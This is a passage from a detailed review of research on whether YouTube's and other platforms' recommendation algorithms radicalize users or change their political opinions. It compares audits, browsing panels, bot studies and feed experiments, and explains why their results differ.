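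Some experimental evidence also suggests that recommendations affect choices. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* describes a study in which nudges led frequent YouTube users to watch more balanced news, although their attitudes did not detectably change. So what people watch isn't fixed in advance, at least over the length of such a study.

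Hosseinmardi and colleagues acknowledge that preferences and recommendations influence each other. They reply to critics that people have considerable agency and might have watched the same videos, or worse ones, without recommendations. They cite research showing that closing Parler, a right-wing social network, had little effect on how much conspiratorial content its users consumed, because they found it elsewhere. This is a good reason to expect that many committed viewers would find far-right videos without YouTube's help. But Parler's users were already in the habit of consuming such content, so the example offers little evidence about how people start.

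The objection undermines the broader claim that "a user's preferences are the primary determinant of their experience", if that means preferences the recommender had no part in forming. Researchers could test that claim better by following people from before they first watched far-right videos. The objection doesn't undermine the narrower finding that the recommender tended to offer far-right viewers milder videos than they went on to watch.

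### A comparison with the person's actual path

The control bot also may not represent viewing without recommendations. Reissman and Gardiner write that the bots either followed the recommendations or "completely ignored them". The control bot did ignore the recommendations on its own screen, but it was copying a real person, and some of the 60 videos on its path probably came from that person's sidebar or homepage.

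The experiment compares a person's ordinary viewing, recommendations included, with what would happen if the recommender made every choice. It therefore doesn't show what the person would have watched without recommendations. Hosseinmardi and colleagues criticize earlier research for this same gap, and Elizabeth Nolan Brown presents the bots as the solution to it. She also quotes a more accurate summary by Horta Ribeiro, who wrote that a person who randomly followed the algorithm would probably consume less radical content than they usually do.

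A recommender can seem to moderate a person's viewing while supplying all of the extreme videos. If a sidebar has 20 suggestions, 16 scoring zero and four scoring 0.30, a bot that chooses at random will average 0.06. A man who always clicks on one of the four will average 0.30. Subtracting the bot's average from his gives him a preference of 0.24, even though the sidebar recommended every far-right video he watched. Chen and colleagues found this kind of selection in 2020, but their data also suggest that most viewing of alternative and extremist channels did not come from the sidebar.

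A recommender can also make a person's viewing more moderate on average while increasing the amount of far-right material they watch. Suppose a woman watches ten far-right videos that she finds through links on other sites. She then watches ten sidebar recommendations, three of which are far right. The recommender has lowered the far-right share of her viewing from 100% to 65%, but raised the number of far-right videos from ten to 13. The experiment doesn't test whether she would have stopped at ten without the sidebar or followed more links.

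The timing of the experiment may also have widened the gap. The control bots replayed videos that people had watched between October 2021 and December 2022, which included the US midterm elections. The other bots chose from the recommendations YouTube was making in early 2023. If there was less political news by then, recommendations could have been milder for reasons unrelated to the viewers' preferences. Hosseinmardi and colleagues know of no major changes to the recommender in that time, but they acknowledge that this was not a true field experiment.

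### People the averages could miss

The main experiment copied only centrist and far-right viewers, and the additional one covered the far left. Neither started with people who mainly watched moderately right-wing videos, although many critics thought such viewers were the most likely to move to the far right. Ibrahim and colleagues partly filled this gap with bots that watched right-wing videos. The homepage then offered those bots almost no far-right videos. Even bots that watched 30 right-wing videos and then 30 far-right ones did not receive more far-right recommendations than right-wing ones. Because these bots watched only political videos, they may not represent ordinary conservatives.

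An average can also hide harm to a few people. Hosseinmardi and colleagues designed their sample with rare viewers in mind and included every history in the heaviest far-right group, an advantage over surveys, which seldom reach such people. But someone whom the recommender is only beginning to introduce to extreme videos would not yet belong to that group. That person would look like an ordinary viewer, and the experiment copied only 32 centrist histories. In Chen and colleagues' data, 1.0% of participants followed at least one "rabbit hole" to an extremist channel. If 1% of centrist viewers were susceptible, a random sample of 32 would have about a 72% chance of including none of them (0.99³²). Even within the sample, a few centrists could have received extreme recommendations while the average gap stayed small. Similarly, problematic channels were rare overall in Haroon and colleagues'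 audit but reached about a third of the puppets.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues limit their conclusions to YouTube after its 2019 changes. They write that testing whether the older recommender behaved differently would require recreating YouTube as it was before the changes, which they believe is impossible.

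## Experiments that measure whether opinions change

Audits and browsing records measure what YouTube recommends and what people watch, but critics worried mainly about what people come to believe. Chen and colleagues surveyed their participants' attitudes only before recording what they watched, so they could not see whether that viewing changed anyone's mind. Researchers have to question the same people before and after viewing to detect a change, and they also have to alter the recommendations for a randomly chosen group to show that recommendations caused it.

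Several teams have tested whether changing an algorithm changes people's opinions, using an imitation of YouTube and real platforms. Most found that it changed what people saw much more than what they thought. Two recent experiments on X, formerly Twitter, did find effects on attitudes, and one of them suggests that some earlier experiments were poorly suited to detecting such effects.

### An imitation of YouTube

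The most direct test of YouTube's recommendations is *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025), by Naijia Liu, Xinlan Emily Hu and colleagues. They built a website that looked like YouTube, with real YouTube videos, and recruited 8,883 Americans for four experiments. Study 1 was about gun control, which sharply divides the parties. Studies 2 to 4 were about the minimum wage, where opinions are less partisan and might be easier to change. The researchers avoided subjects such as white nationalism and vaccine skepticism for ethical reasons.

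In Studies 1 to 3, participants answered questions about the issue and visited the site about a week later. They started with an assigned video and chose each later one from four recommendations, watching up to five videos in all. They could skip a video after 30 seconds. Sessions averaged 23 minutes, and participants answered the questions again immediately afterward.

The researchers drew the recommendations from YouTube's own suggestions but changed the mix. In the "slanted" version, three of the four recommendations took the same side as the video the person had just watched, and in the "balanced" version, two did. Participants who were already liberal or conservative on the issue began with a video they were likely to agree with, while moderates began with a liberal or conservative one chosen at random.

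Liu and colleagues combined the answers on policy into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). These are the effects of slanted recommendations compared with balanced ones:

| Participants | Effect on the videos they chose | Effect on their opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals | Liberal share up 6 percentage points | None detected |
| Conservatives | Liberal share down 12 percentage points | 0.03 more conservative in Study 3, none detected in Studies 1 and 2 |
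| Moderates who began with a liberal video | Liberal share up | None detected |
| Moderates who began with a conservative video | Liberal share down | 0.05 more conservative in Study 3, none detected in Studies 1 and 2 |

The largest of these effects, 0.05, is equivalent to one participant in five moving a single step on every five-point question. The slanted recommendations had no consistent effect on trust in the media or feelings toward the political parties.

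A failure to detect an effect means little if the study was too small to find one. Each of these three studies had an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.02 to 0.04, depending on the study, so they would probably have detected a large shift in typical viewers' opinions if slanted recommendations had caused one in a single sitting.

The experiments also showed that the videos could persuade people. Among moderates who received slanted recommendations, those assigned a conservative first video ended up slightly more conservative than those assigned a liberal one. The estimated differences were two to three times the smallest effect of the algorithm that the studies could reliably detect.

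But the slanted recommendations changed people's viewing only a little. Participants made at most four choices, so a shift of 12 percentage points is about half a video per person, and a shift of 6 points is about a quarter. If replacing a whole liberal video with a conservative one moved opinions by 0.04, replacing half a video might move them by 0.02, which the studies could easily have missed. The results are good evidence that a moderate tilt in recommendations has little immediate effect, but much weaker evidence about the effect of a feed that is almost entirely one-sided.

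In Study 4, Liu and colleagues tested escalation by assigning 1,032 people to fixed sequences of minimum-wage videos that either stayed equally extreme or became more so. They had to create the escalation artificially because their analysis of video transcripts found that YouTube's recommendations beside extreme videos were slightly more moderate than the videos themselves. Almost 90% of participants said they had learned something, but the escalating sequences did not detectably change opinions more than the constant ones did.

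Study 4 provides weaker evidence than the larger studies. If it had equal numbers of liberals, moderates and conservatives, only about 170 conservatives watched each kind of sequence, and the researchers do not report the smallest effect it could detect. An increasingly extreme series of arguments about wages is also very different from a path that ends in Holocaust denial.

Liu and colleagues argue that 23 minutes is long enough to change opinions, because the typical persuasion experiment published in the same journal over the previous decade exposed people to its material for only 101 seconds, and videos lasting about a minute have changed opinions on immigration and welfare. This is a good reason to expect some effect from a single session if recommendations are powerfully persuasive, but it doesn't help establish what happens after hundreds of sessions.

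### Changing the recommendations on real accounts

In *Nudging recommendation algorithms increases news consumption and diversity on YouTube*, Yu, Haroon and colleagues (2024) ran a longer experiment on YouTube itself. They asked 2,142 frequent users to install a browser extension for a month. After a week of recording, one group's extensions played videos from reliable, politically balanced news channels in the background for two weeks. These participants did not watch the videos, but YouTube treated the videos as part of their viewing history.

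YouTube then recommended more news to these people, and they watched more of it. Their political viewing also became less one-sided, especially among conservatives, and the change persisted after the background videos stopped. Yet a survey found no effect on polarization, belief in false claims or support for democratic norms. The extension showed another group a banner about the benefits of following the news, which had no observable effect on what they watched.

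Yu and colleagues also found that recommendations had more influence on what people watched than their viewing had on later recommendations. However, the experiment only pushed people toward mainstream news, and a push toward extremist videos could affect attitudes differently.

### Two surveys a year apart

Chandio and Nithyanand (2025), in *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics*, followed people for much longer and measured something closer to radicalization. They surveyed 1,100 Americans in August 2021 and again in August 2022, and obtained their YouTube histories for the year in between. Each participant answered questions about two of five issues (race, abortion, immigration, vaccines and climate change). Participants also rated their willingness to support illegal or violent action on behalf of their own views on a seven-point scale.

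For each person, the researchers used the issue on which this willingness had risen most. The average change was 0.47 points, with a standard deviation of 0.98. They labeled people "more extreme" if their change was more than one standard deviation above the average, or a rise of more than 1.45 points. A person who went from 1 to 2.5 would be labeled "more extreme" while still rejecting violence.

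This method makes the group seem more meaningful than it is. It labeled 158 people, or 14.4%, "more extreme", but in any bell-shaped distribution about 16% of people are more than one standard deviation above the average. Using each person's largest change also pushes the average up. Someone whose score rose by one point on abortion and fell by one point on vaccines would count as having moved one point toward extremism. So random variation in people's answers could have produced much of the average rise and put some people in the "more extreme" group.

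Chandio and Nithyanand compared 52 people who had become more extreme with 286 whose views had stayed about the same, excluding anyone with fewer than 50 recorded videos. They used word lists to measure the language in video titles and transcripts. The videos watched by the "more extreme" group contained 6.8% more angry language and 13% more language about injustice and unfair treatment, but 5.8% less language about out-groups.

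The differences are statistically significant by the researchers' test, but the test exaggerates how certain the differences are. The researchers drew a random person and then one of that person's videos, repeated this thousands of times, and treated each draw as a separate observation, even though one side of the comparison had only 52 people. With so many draws, even a 0.6% difference in language about power counted as significant.

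Anger and grievance in the videos watched by the "more extreme" group also fell during the year. The paper's text gives declines of 31% and 20%, although its quarterly figures imply about 27% and 37%. In the other group, anger rose by 11%. This pattern doesn't fit a simple account in which people watch angrier and angrier videos as they become more extreme. The early videos might still have changed people's views, but the researchers surveyed them only at the start and end, so they cannot tell when the change occurred.

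Even a steady rise in anger would not show that the videos made anyone more extreme. People who were growing angrier for other reasons, such as vaccine mandates or a lost job, might have sought out angrier videos. They might also have followed the same events on television or other sites, which the study did not track. The study also did not record recommendations, so it cannot show whether YouTube led people to the videos or they went looking for them.

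The researchers then examined the channels that the "more extreme" group watched especially heavily. Videos from these channels contained 39.8% more anger than videos from channels the group watched relatively little. But much of that gap may reflect the difference between news and entertainment. About 70% of the heavily watched channels were news channels, including CNN, MSNBC and Fox, compared with 34% of the others, which included FailArmy and The Kelly Clarkson Show.

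Chandio and Nithyanand also tested whether changes in what creators published came before changes in what people watched. Their method, Granger causality, checks whether past values of one series improve forecasts of another. In the "more extreme" group, anger in newly published videos helped predict anger in the videos people watched about three days later, and the reverse was also true. This could mean creators and audiences influence each other, as Rebecca Lewis described. But a war or a court ruling could also raise anger in both series at slightly different times. The researchers ran 24 of these tests and reported the most favorable time lag for each, so some of the six significant results may be due to chance. They acknowledge that the method cannot establish causation.

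### Chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram

The largest experiments on real platforms took place during the 2020 US election, when Meta let outside academics work with its researchers to study Facebook and Instagram. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) randomly switched some users from the normal algorithmic feed to a chronological one, which shows the newest posts first. The experiment ran from September 24 to December 23, with about 23,000 participants on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram (Princeton SPIA, 2023).

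The chronological feed changed people's experience considerably. The Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023) reports that participants with the algorithmic feed spent 73% more time on the platforms than the average US user, while those with the chronological feed spent 37% more. Compared with the algorithmic feed, the chronological feed reduced time spent by about a fifth. On Facebook, it also increased political content by 15.2% and content from untrustworthy sources by 68.8%, and cut uncivil posts by 43%.

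Even so, after three months Guess and colleagues found no significant effect on political knowledge, disagreement over issues, or affective polarization, which is the gap between people's feelings toward their own party and toward the other. A companion experiment, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), showed a group of Facebook users about a third less content from politically like-minded sources. Among the 23,377 participants, it found no measurable effect on eight attitudes, including ideological extremity and belief in false claims.

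These experiments lasted much longer than Liu and colleagues' sessions, but the participants were still exposed to ranking algorithms. Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, notes that people with the chronological feed spent more time on TikTok and YouTube, and that their friends' feeds still used the algorithm. A post that the algorithm had made popular among those friends could still reach the participants.

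Ranking can also change what people post. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* points out that if an algorithm rewards angry posts, creators may write more of them, and everyone will see those posts, including people with chronological feeds. Comparing two groups of readers on the same platform cannot measure this effect. On YouTube, this effect would include any change in the videos made by creators like those Lewis studied.

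### The dispute over Meta's emergency measures

During the experiment, Meta also changed the algorithm that served as the comparison. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) reports that Meta introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" measures around the election to limit the spread of false claims about voter fraud. The original paper did not mention them, and the public still doesn't know the exact timing or effects of most of them.

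Using separate data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets dropped by about 24% in the period from November 3, 2020, to March 2021, which covers slightly more than half of the experiment. They argue that changes to Facebook's algorithm may account for a considerable part of the gap between the algorithmic and chronological feeds, and that readers could wrongly conclude that the ordinary algorithm reduces misinformation.

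The objection casts more doubt on the size of the gap than on its direction. Untrustworthy sources supplied 2.6% of the algorithmic feed, and their share of the chronological feed was 68.8% higher, or about 4.4%. If the emergency measures cut the algorithmic figure by 24% for the whole experiment, it would have been about 3.4% without them, still lower than in the chronological feed. This check is rough because the two studies define untrustworthy content differently. Bagchi and colleagues also note that a surge in false election stories may have hidden part of the measures' effect, so the true reduction may have been larger than 24%.

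The objection also limits what the experiment can show about attitudes. Guess and colleagues compared a chronological feed with an algorithm that ran under emergency settings for much of the study. Random assignment makes that comparison fair, but the ordinary algorithm might have had different effects. The researchers warned that a different ranking system could have produced different results. Readers could learn from this warning not to generalize to other algorithms, but not that the one in the study had changed partway through.

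The dispute later widened to include Meta's influence over the research. In *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work* (2025), González-Bailón and Lazer, two members of the academic team, rejected the charge that such collaborations had given companies control over how researchers coded their variables. Their critics answered in *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* that relying on a company's own classifications makes findings harder to replicate. They also argued that the emergency measures raised fundamental questions about the data, since none of the original papers had explicitly mentioned them. The critics are right that the papers should have disclosed the measures, but the omission doesn't show that Meta influenced the findings. The project's terms gave the academics the final say over what they wrote.

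### Two experiments on X

Real-world experiments on platform features usually require the platform's cooperation, which companies rarely give, according to *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (Center for Social Media and Politics, 2025). One way around this is to change the feed inside the user's browser. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues did this on X in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Science, 2025). For 10 days during the 2024 presidential campaign, their software used a language model to find posts that expressed hostility toward political opponents or support for undemocratic acts, then moved these posts up or down in the feeds of 1,256 participants.

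Participants who saw fewer hostile posts became warmer toward the other party, by about two points on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more became colder by a similar amount. The effect was small but appeared within days. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain suggested that this helps explain the earlier null results, because changing how much people see from each political side often does little, while changing how much hostility they see has a measurable effect. The expert also warned against generalizing from short-term effects measured at the height of an election campaign, among people whose feeds were already full of politics.

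In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues tested whether switching an algorithm on has a different effect from switching it off. In 2023 they randomly assigned active US users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks. Some users had been on the chronological feed and others on the algorithmic one, so the researchers could measure a switch in each direction. Nearly 5,000 people took part, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026).

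Switching on X's feed algorithm made people's opinions more conservative. They became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues important to Republicans, such as inflation, immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to regard the criminal investigations into Donald Trump as unacceptable, according to figures quoted from *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. They also became more sympathetic to Russia's position on the war in Ukraine. But they did not become more likely to call themselves Republicans, and their dislike of Democrats did not increase, according to Bocconi University.

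Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. The researchers' explanation is that the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists. As the University of St.Gallen notes, people kept following these accounts after the algorithm was switched off, so the accounts' posts still appeared in the chronological feed.

This result limits what we can conclude from the Facebook and Instagram findings. Guess and colleagues only switched the algorithm off, for people who had mostly used it for years. Their null result shows that three months without the algorithm didn't undo any effects it might have had, but it could still have changed opinions earlier. The X results don't prove that Facebook's algorithm did so when people first encountered it, since X in 2023 was a different platform with different content. People who had chosen X's chronological feed may also have been easier to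 influence than those who had chosen the algorithmic one, which could explain part of the difference between switching the algorithm on and switching it off.

The same could happen on YouTube, where people can stay subscribed to a channel after YouTube stops recommending it. An experiment that turned off recommendations for existing subscribers might find no effect on their beliefs, even if earlier recommendations had helped shape them.

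### Slow change in a small group

All of these experiments estimate average effects, but browsing records show that most extremist viewing comes from a tiny minority. If 1% of participants were susceptible to radicalization, and slanted recommendations moved all of them from one end of Liu and colleagues' scale to the other, the average would change by only 0.01, less than the smallest effect the studies could reliably detect.

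A larger sample could detect smaller effects, but the number of people needed is roughly proportional to one divided by the square of the effect's size. If 2,500 people are enough to detect an effect of 0.03, detecting 0.01 would take about 22,500, and detecting 0.005 would take about 90,000. Liu and colleagues had difficulty recruiting even 2,500 suitable people at a time. They also looked for larger effects in groups defined by age, education, political interest and YouTube use, and found none. But a susceptible minority may not differ from other people in any of these ways.

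Liu and colleagues measured opinions immediately after a single session, so their data cannot show whether small effects add up over time. If each session moved someone's opinion by 0.005 and the effects lasted, 100 sessions would move it by half the scale. If each effect faded within a day or two, the total would stay close to zero.

A seven-week experiment on X changed opinions on current issues but not party identity, which the researchers think may take much longer to shift. The experiments on Facebook and Instagram found no sign of change building up over three months, but they tested removing an influence that most participants had already been exposed to for years.

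The null results are still strong evidence against the broadest version of the critics' claim. If recommendations were quickly radicalizing large numbers of ordinary viewers, slanted ones should have produced larger and more consistent changes than Liu and colleagues found. The results are much weaker evidence about someone like Caleb Cain, whose views changed over several years. None of the experiments recruited people in his position and followed them for that long, and no ethical experiment could show such people white nationalist videos to see whether they came to believe them.

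## Why the studies reach different answers

More than a third of Haroon and colleagues' sock puppet accounts received a recommendation from a "problematic" channel. About 1% of Chen and colleagues' participants followed a rabbit hole to an extremist channel. When Hosseinmardi and colleagues' bots followed only the recommender's suggestions, they watched milder videos than the people whose viewing they had copied. These results can all be true because they concern different viewers and different comparisons.

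### What each study compared

The table's last column refers to the five links in the rabbit hole claim: (1) recommendations of extreme videos to people who have not sought them, (2) escalation, (3) people following the recommendations, (4) more extreme viewing as a result, and (5) changed beliefs or conduct.

| Study | Years covered | Whose behavior | Comparison | Meaning of "extreme" | Links tested |
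|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, comments | Up to 2018 | People who commented | Commenters on milder channels and on media channels | Channels that two researchers labeled Alt-right | None directly (movement without its cause) |
| Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, random walks | May to July 2019 | Simulated visitors with no history | Walks from different groups of channels | Same labels | 1, 2 |
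| Ledwich and Zaitsev | 2019 | Anonymous visitors | Recommendations into and out of each group | Channel labels on which two of three people agreed | 1 |
| Hosseinmardi and colleagues, browsing panel | 2016 to 2019 | 309,813 Americans on desktops | Early and late in a session, YouTube and other sites | Earlier teams' channel labels, plus software guesses | 2 to 4 together, indirectly |
| Brown and colleagues | Fall 2020 | 1,639 volunteers with their own accounts | Free choices and set rules, earlier and later steps | Position on a scale built from Reddit forums | 1, 2 |
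| Chen and colleagues | July to December 2020 | 1,181 Americans on desktops | Recommendations shown and followed, subscribers and others | Channel lists from researchers, a journalist and monitoring groups | 1, 3, and 2 for single steps |
| Haroon and colleagues | By early 2022 | 100,000 trained puppets | Left and right histories, earlier and later steps | One-sided Twitter audience, or a list of "problematic" channels | 1, 2 |
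| Hosseinmardi and colleagues, bots | Histories from 2021 and 2022, bots in 2023 | Bots copying 125 histories | What a person watched and what the recommender served | Channel score at least two standard deviations right of average | 2, part of 4 |
| Chandio and Nithyanand | 2021 to 2022 | 1,100 people surveyed twice | People who became "more extreme" and people who did not | Support for illegal or violent action | 5, without showing cause |
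| Liu and colleagues | Published 2025 | 8,883 users of an imitation YouTube | Slanted and balanced recommendations | None in the main experiments, which measured policy views | 3, 5 |

No study tests all five links. Nobody has followed the same people from a first extreme recommendation, through months of viewing, to a change in their beliefs.

Changing only the definition of "extreme" can reverse a study's conclusion. Ledwich and Zaitsev concluded that YouTube discourages visits to extremist content. Haroon and colleagues, in the 2022 version of their paper, cite the same study as showing that 16% of recommendation paths led from moderate channels to extreme ones. That reading requires a much broader definition of "extreme", because Ledwich and Zaitsev found that almost no recommendations led from mainstream channels to conspiracy or white identitarian channels.

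### The amplification paradox

Audits suggested that YouTube's recommendations favor extreme videos, but browsing records suggested that recommendations were not the main reason people watched those videos. *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West, 2023) presents a simulation in which both findings hold.

The simulation has 600 users, arranged from left to right, and 600 videos: 75 Far Left, 125 Left, 200 Center, 125 Right and 75 Far Right. Each user likes each topic by a fixed amount, called "utility". Center videos appeal to many users, while Far Right videos appeal strongly to a few at one end and hardly at all to anyone else.

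The recommender uses collaborative filtering, which means that it suggests what similar users have watched. It finds the ten users whose histories most resemble a given user's and scores each video:

score = total similarity of the neighbors who watched it ÷ total similarity of all the neighbors

If a user's three neighbors have similarities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a video that the first and third have watched scores 0.7. The recommender offers 20 videos at a time. After the users have built up histories by following their tastes, the researchers replace one user at a time with a newcomer who has watched a single video.

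In the first test, newcomers click at random, as many audits do. Wherever they start, the share of Far Left and Far Right recommendations grows. For those who start with a Far Right video, the Far Right share rises from about 13% at the first step, close to the 12.5% of the catalog that is Far Right, to 17% at the twentieth. This is probably because fans of a niche topic watch the same few videos, so their histories are very similar. A random clicker who watches a couple of those videos starts to look like one of the fans.

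In the second test, newcomers choose videos in proportion to how much they like each one. Those who start in the center rarely receive or choose extreme videos. Even those who start on the Far Right watch no more extreme material than they would if they picked from the whole catalog according to taste. On average, users watch less of it, so by this measure the recommender "deamplifies" extreme videos.

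Horta Ribeiro and colleagues compare their model to an "existence proof". It shows that one simple system, with one set of parameters, can produce both findings, but it doesn't show that YouTube works this way. Nothing in the model depends on politics, and the researchers expect the same pattern for any niche subject, such as Japanese carpentry.

The model also leaves out much of what worried the critics. In it, users' tastes never change, whereas Tufekci argued that the recommender changes what people want. Its baseline is a person who can choose from the entire catalog, so someone who would never have heard of a white nationalist channel without YouTube's suggestion could still count as watching less of it than their taste implies.

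Results also change with the baseline. *Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems* (2025) measures amplification against each user's own history, using items that carry content warnings for things like gore. Personalized algorithms amplified these items least. Recommending the most popular items amplified them most in one dataset, and random selection did in the other. Random selection doesn't favor any item, but by this measure it amplifies gore for users who usually avoid it, because it shows them more gore than their history contains.

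Studies can also disagree about whether recommendations widen or narrow the range of items people consume, depending on whether they compare users at one moment or follow them over time. In simulations, people who rely more on recommendations can end up consuming a wider range than people who rely on them less. But *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) finds that when the degree of reliance stays fixed, each person's range shrinks over time.

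### A platform with 1,000 viewers

An invented example can show how four methods would describe the same platform. The platform has 1,000 viewers, who each watch 100 videos a month. Ten of them seek out extreme videos and each watch 60 of them a month, finding 45 through subscriptions and outside links and 15 in the sidebar. The other 990 watch only ordinary videos, except for five who each click on one extreme recommendation out of curiosity.

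The sidebar shows 20 suggestions beside every video. Eight of the 20 (40%) are extreme for anyone who has watched at least ten extreme videos. For everyone else, 1% are extreme, or on average one suggestion in every five sidebars.

| Method | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random walk of 20 steps with no history | 1 − 0.99²⁰ | 18% of walks reach an extreme video |
| Puppet trained on extreme videos | 40% ÷ 1% | Extreme suggestions are 40 times as common as for a new visitor |
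| Browsing panel of all 1,000 viewers | (10 × 60 + 5) ÷ 100,000 | Extreme videos are 0.6% of viewing, and ten people account for 99% of that |
| Bot that copies one of the ten, then picks sidebar videos at random | 40% − 60% | The extreme share falls by 20 percentage points |

All four results are correct, but someone who saw only the first might warn that the platform exposes newcomers to extremism, while someone who saw only the last might praise it for making extremists more moderate.

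Each result is also easy to misread. The random walk greatly overstates how much extreme video the 990 ordinary viewers watch, because they receive 19,800 extreme suggestions in a month (990 × 100 × 20 × 1%) and click on five. The sidebar delivers a quarter of the extreme videos that the ten committed viewers watch, although the bot result might suggest that the recommender supplies none. A bot that copied an ordinary viewer would also give the opposite answer, since random clicking would raise that viewer's extreme share from almost nothing to 1%.

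None of the methods shows how the ten became interested in extreme channels. Four of them may have first found one in the sidebar two years ago and then subscribed, but the table would be the same if none of them had, or all ten.

### The same dozen people, counted differently

The five curious viewers are 0.5% of the platform's audience and a third of the 15 people who watched anything extreme, but their five clicks are 0.005% of all views. Chen and colleagues' real data vary just as widely. In their study, 1.0% of participants, about 12 of 1,181, followed a rabbit hole to an extremist channel. The confidence interval of 0.3% to 1.8% corresponds to between four and 21 people.

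| Rabbit holes that ended at an extremist channel, as | Estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all video visits | 0.002% | 0.001% to 0.003% |
| Share of visits to extremist channels | 0.4% | 0.2% to 0.6% |
| Share of participants | 1.0% | 0.3% to 1.8% |
| Share of participants who watched any extremist channel | 16% | 5% to 30% |
| Number of US adults, if the sample represents them | 2.6 million | 0.8 to 4.6 million |

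The second and fourth rows are the published figures divided by extremist channels' share of visits (0.51%) and of participants (6.1%), and their ranges don't include the uncertainty in those two numbers. The last row uses the 2020 adult population of about 258 million.

These percentages are easy to attach to the wrong total. An Atlantic article quoted in Thought Shrapnel's *An end to rabbit hole radicalization?* describes rabbit holes as "only 0.002 percent of all views of extremist-channel videos". The 0.002% is actually their share of all visits to YouTube videos, and their share of visits to extremist channels is about 200 times larger.

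The 2.6 million is an estimate of how many adults would have followed at least one such recommendation in a few months. One of the known cases ended at a video about ancient Ireland. Nobody knows how many of these people watched a second video or changed their views. The range around the estimate covers only sampling error. It doesn't account for disputed channel labels, which could make the estimate too high, or for the missing data from phones and the homepage, which could make it too low.

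The range for visits is probably too narrow. It matches a calculation that treats every visit as independent, but about 12 people made about 22 visits, so some made more than one. Adding or removing one of those people could change the total noticeably.

The earlier browsing panel shows a similar contrast between shares and totals. The far-right group averaged 0.05% of users, but Hosseinmardi and colleagues estimate that about 335,000 Americans watched far-right content at least once in an average month.

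Two of the studies produced similar percentages, but neither confirms the other because they measure different things. Brown's team told The Markup that about 3% of their users went down a rabbit hole, based on the recommendations those users received when they had to keep clicking for 20 steps. In Chen's study, 3.0% of participants followed a rabbit hole to an alternative or extremist channel, based on single clicks they made freely over several months.

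### How an audit's settings change its result

Even audits with the same basic design can disagree. In *How Audit Methods Impact Our Understanding of YouTube's Recommendation Systems*, Chandio, Dar and Nithyanand (2024) changed one setting at a time. Their sock-puppet accounts watched 32 training videos, opened a "seed" video and followed recommendations for ten steps along five paths. The researchers recorded at least 40 suggestions at each step. They collected 96 of these trees of recommendations and ran the versions they were comparing at the same time.

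One training set consisted of obscure videos, averaging 25,000 views, from forums such as those for climate skeptics and flat-Earth believers. The other consisted of popular videos on the same topics, averaging 5.9 million views and including debunkings of the flat Earth. The seed video was also either obscure or popular.

The seed video affected the popularity of the recommended videos more than the 32 videos before it did. Among puppets with obscure histories, recommended videos averaged 4.9 million views after a popular seed and 1.7 million after an obscure one. After allowing for differences between identical trees, the researchers estimate that changing the seed shifted average views by 1.5 to 2.9 million, compared with 0.8 to 1.8 million for changing the whole training set. An audit can therefore appear to find a bias toward mainstream or fringe videos because of the video it starts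 from.

The number of steps had the largest effect. Recommended videos averaged 13.7 million views at the first step and 6.0 million at the tenth. The variety of channels, measured as entropy, fell from 4.59 to 3.12 bits, roughly equivalent to going from 24 equally common channels to nine. Deeper audits therefore find more obscure videos from a narrower range of channels. Few people go that deep in one sitting. Hosseinmardi and colleagues report that in the 2016 to 2019 panel, 80% of sessions contained a single video, and 55% of all videos were in sessions of four or fewer.

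Some shortcuts made no detectable difference. Puppets that watched 10% of each training video received recommendations similar to those of puppets that watched 25%, and there was no clear difference between 25%, 50% and 100% either. Browsers that kept YouTube's cookies did about as well as logged-in accounts. These results support the design that Haroon and colleagues used, with 30 seconds per video and no accounts. But each test compared only four trees with four others, so they could have missed moderate differences. In Hosseinmardi and colleagues' trials, by contrast, logged-out browsers and logged-in accounts differed in how closely the recommendations matched what the bot had watched, and they used only logged-in bots.

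Ibrahim and colleagues found in 2023 that YouTube's recommendations lean left, while Haroon's audit suggested they lean right. Chandio and colleagues point to three possible explanations: the studies differed in how they handled accounts, how much of each video their bots watched, and which seed videos they chose. Their own results mainly support the choice of seed videos as the explanation, since watch time and cookies had no detectable effect.

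Chance and timing can matter as much as design. The researchers ran two batches of puppets with identical settings, all watching half of each training video. The recommended videos averaged 7.8 million views in one batch and 12.1 million in the other, a larger gap than the effect of swapping the seed. The researchers protected the seed comparison from such swings by running both versions at the same time, but separate teams working months apart can't do this.

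### Counting studies for and against

One way to summarize the conflicting results is to count the studies on each side. In *Systematic review*, Yesilada and Lewandowsky (2022) searched four databases in late 2020, asked colleagues for further papers, and screened 1,187 studies of YouTube recommendations and "problematic" content. They kept 23, of which 14 implicated the recommender, seven had mixed results, and two did not implicate it.

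The count of 14 to two is less decisive than it sounds, because only four of the 23 studies took personalization into account. The review also covers much more than political extremism, including vaccines, pseudoscience and videos unsuitable for children. It counts a study against the recommender if the study found narrowing, where YouTube suggests more problematic videos to someone already watching one.

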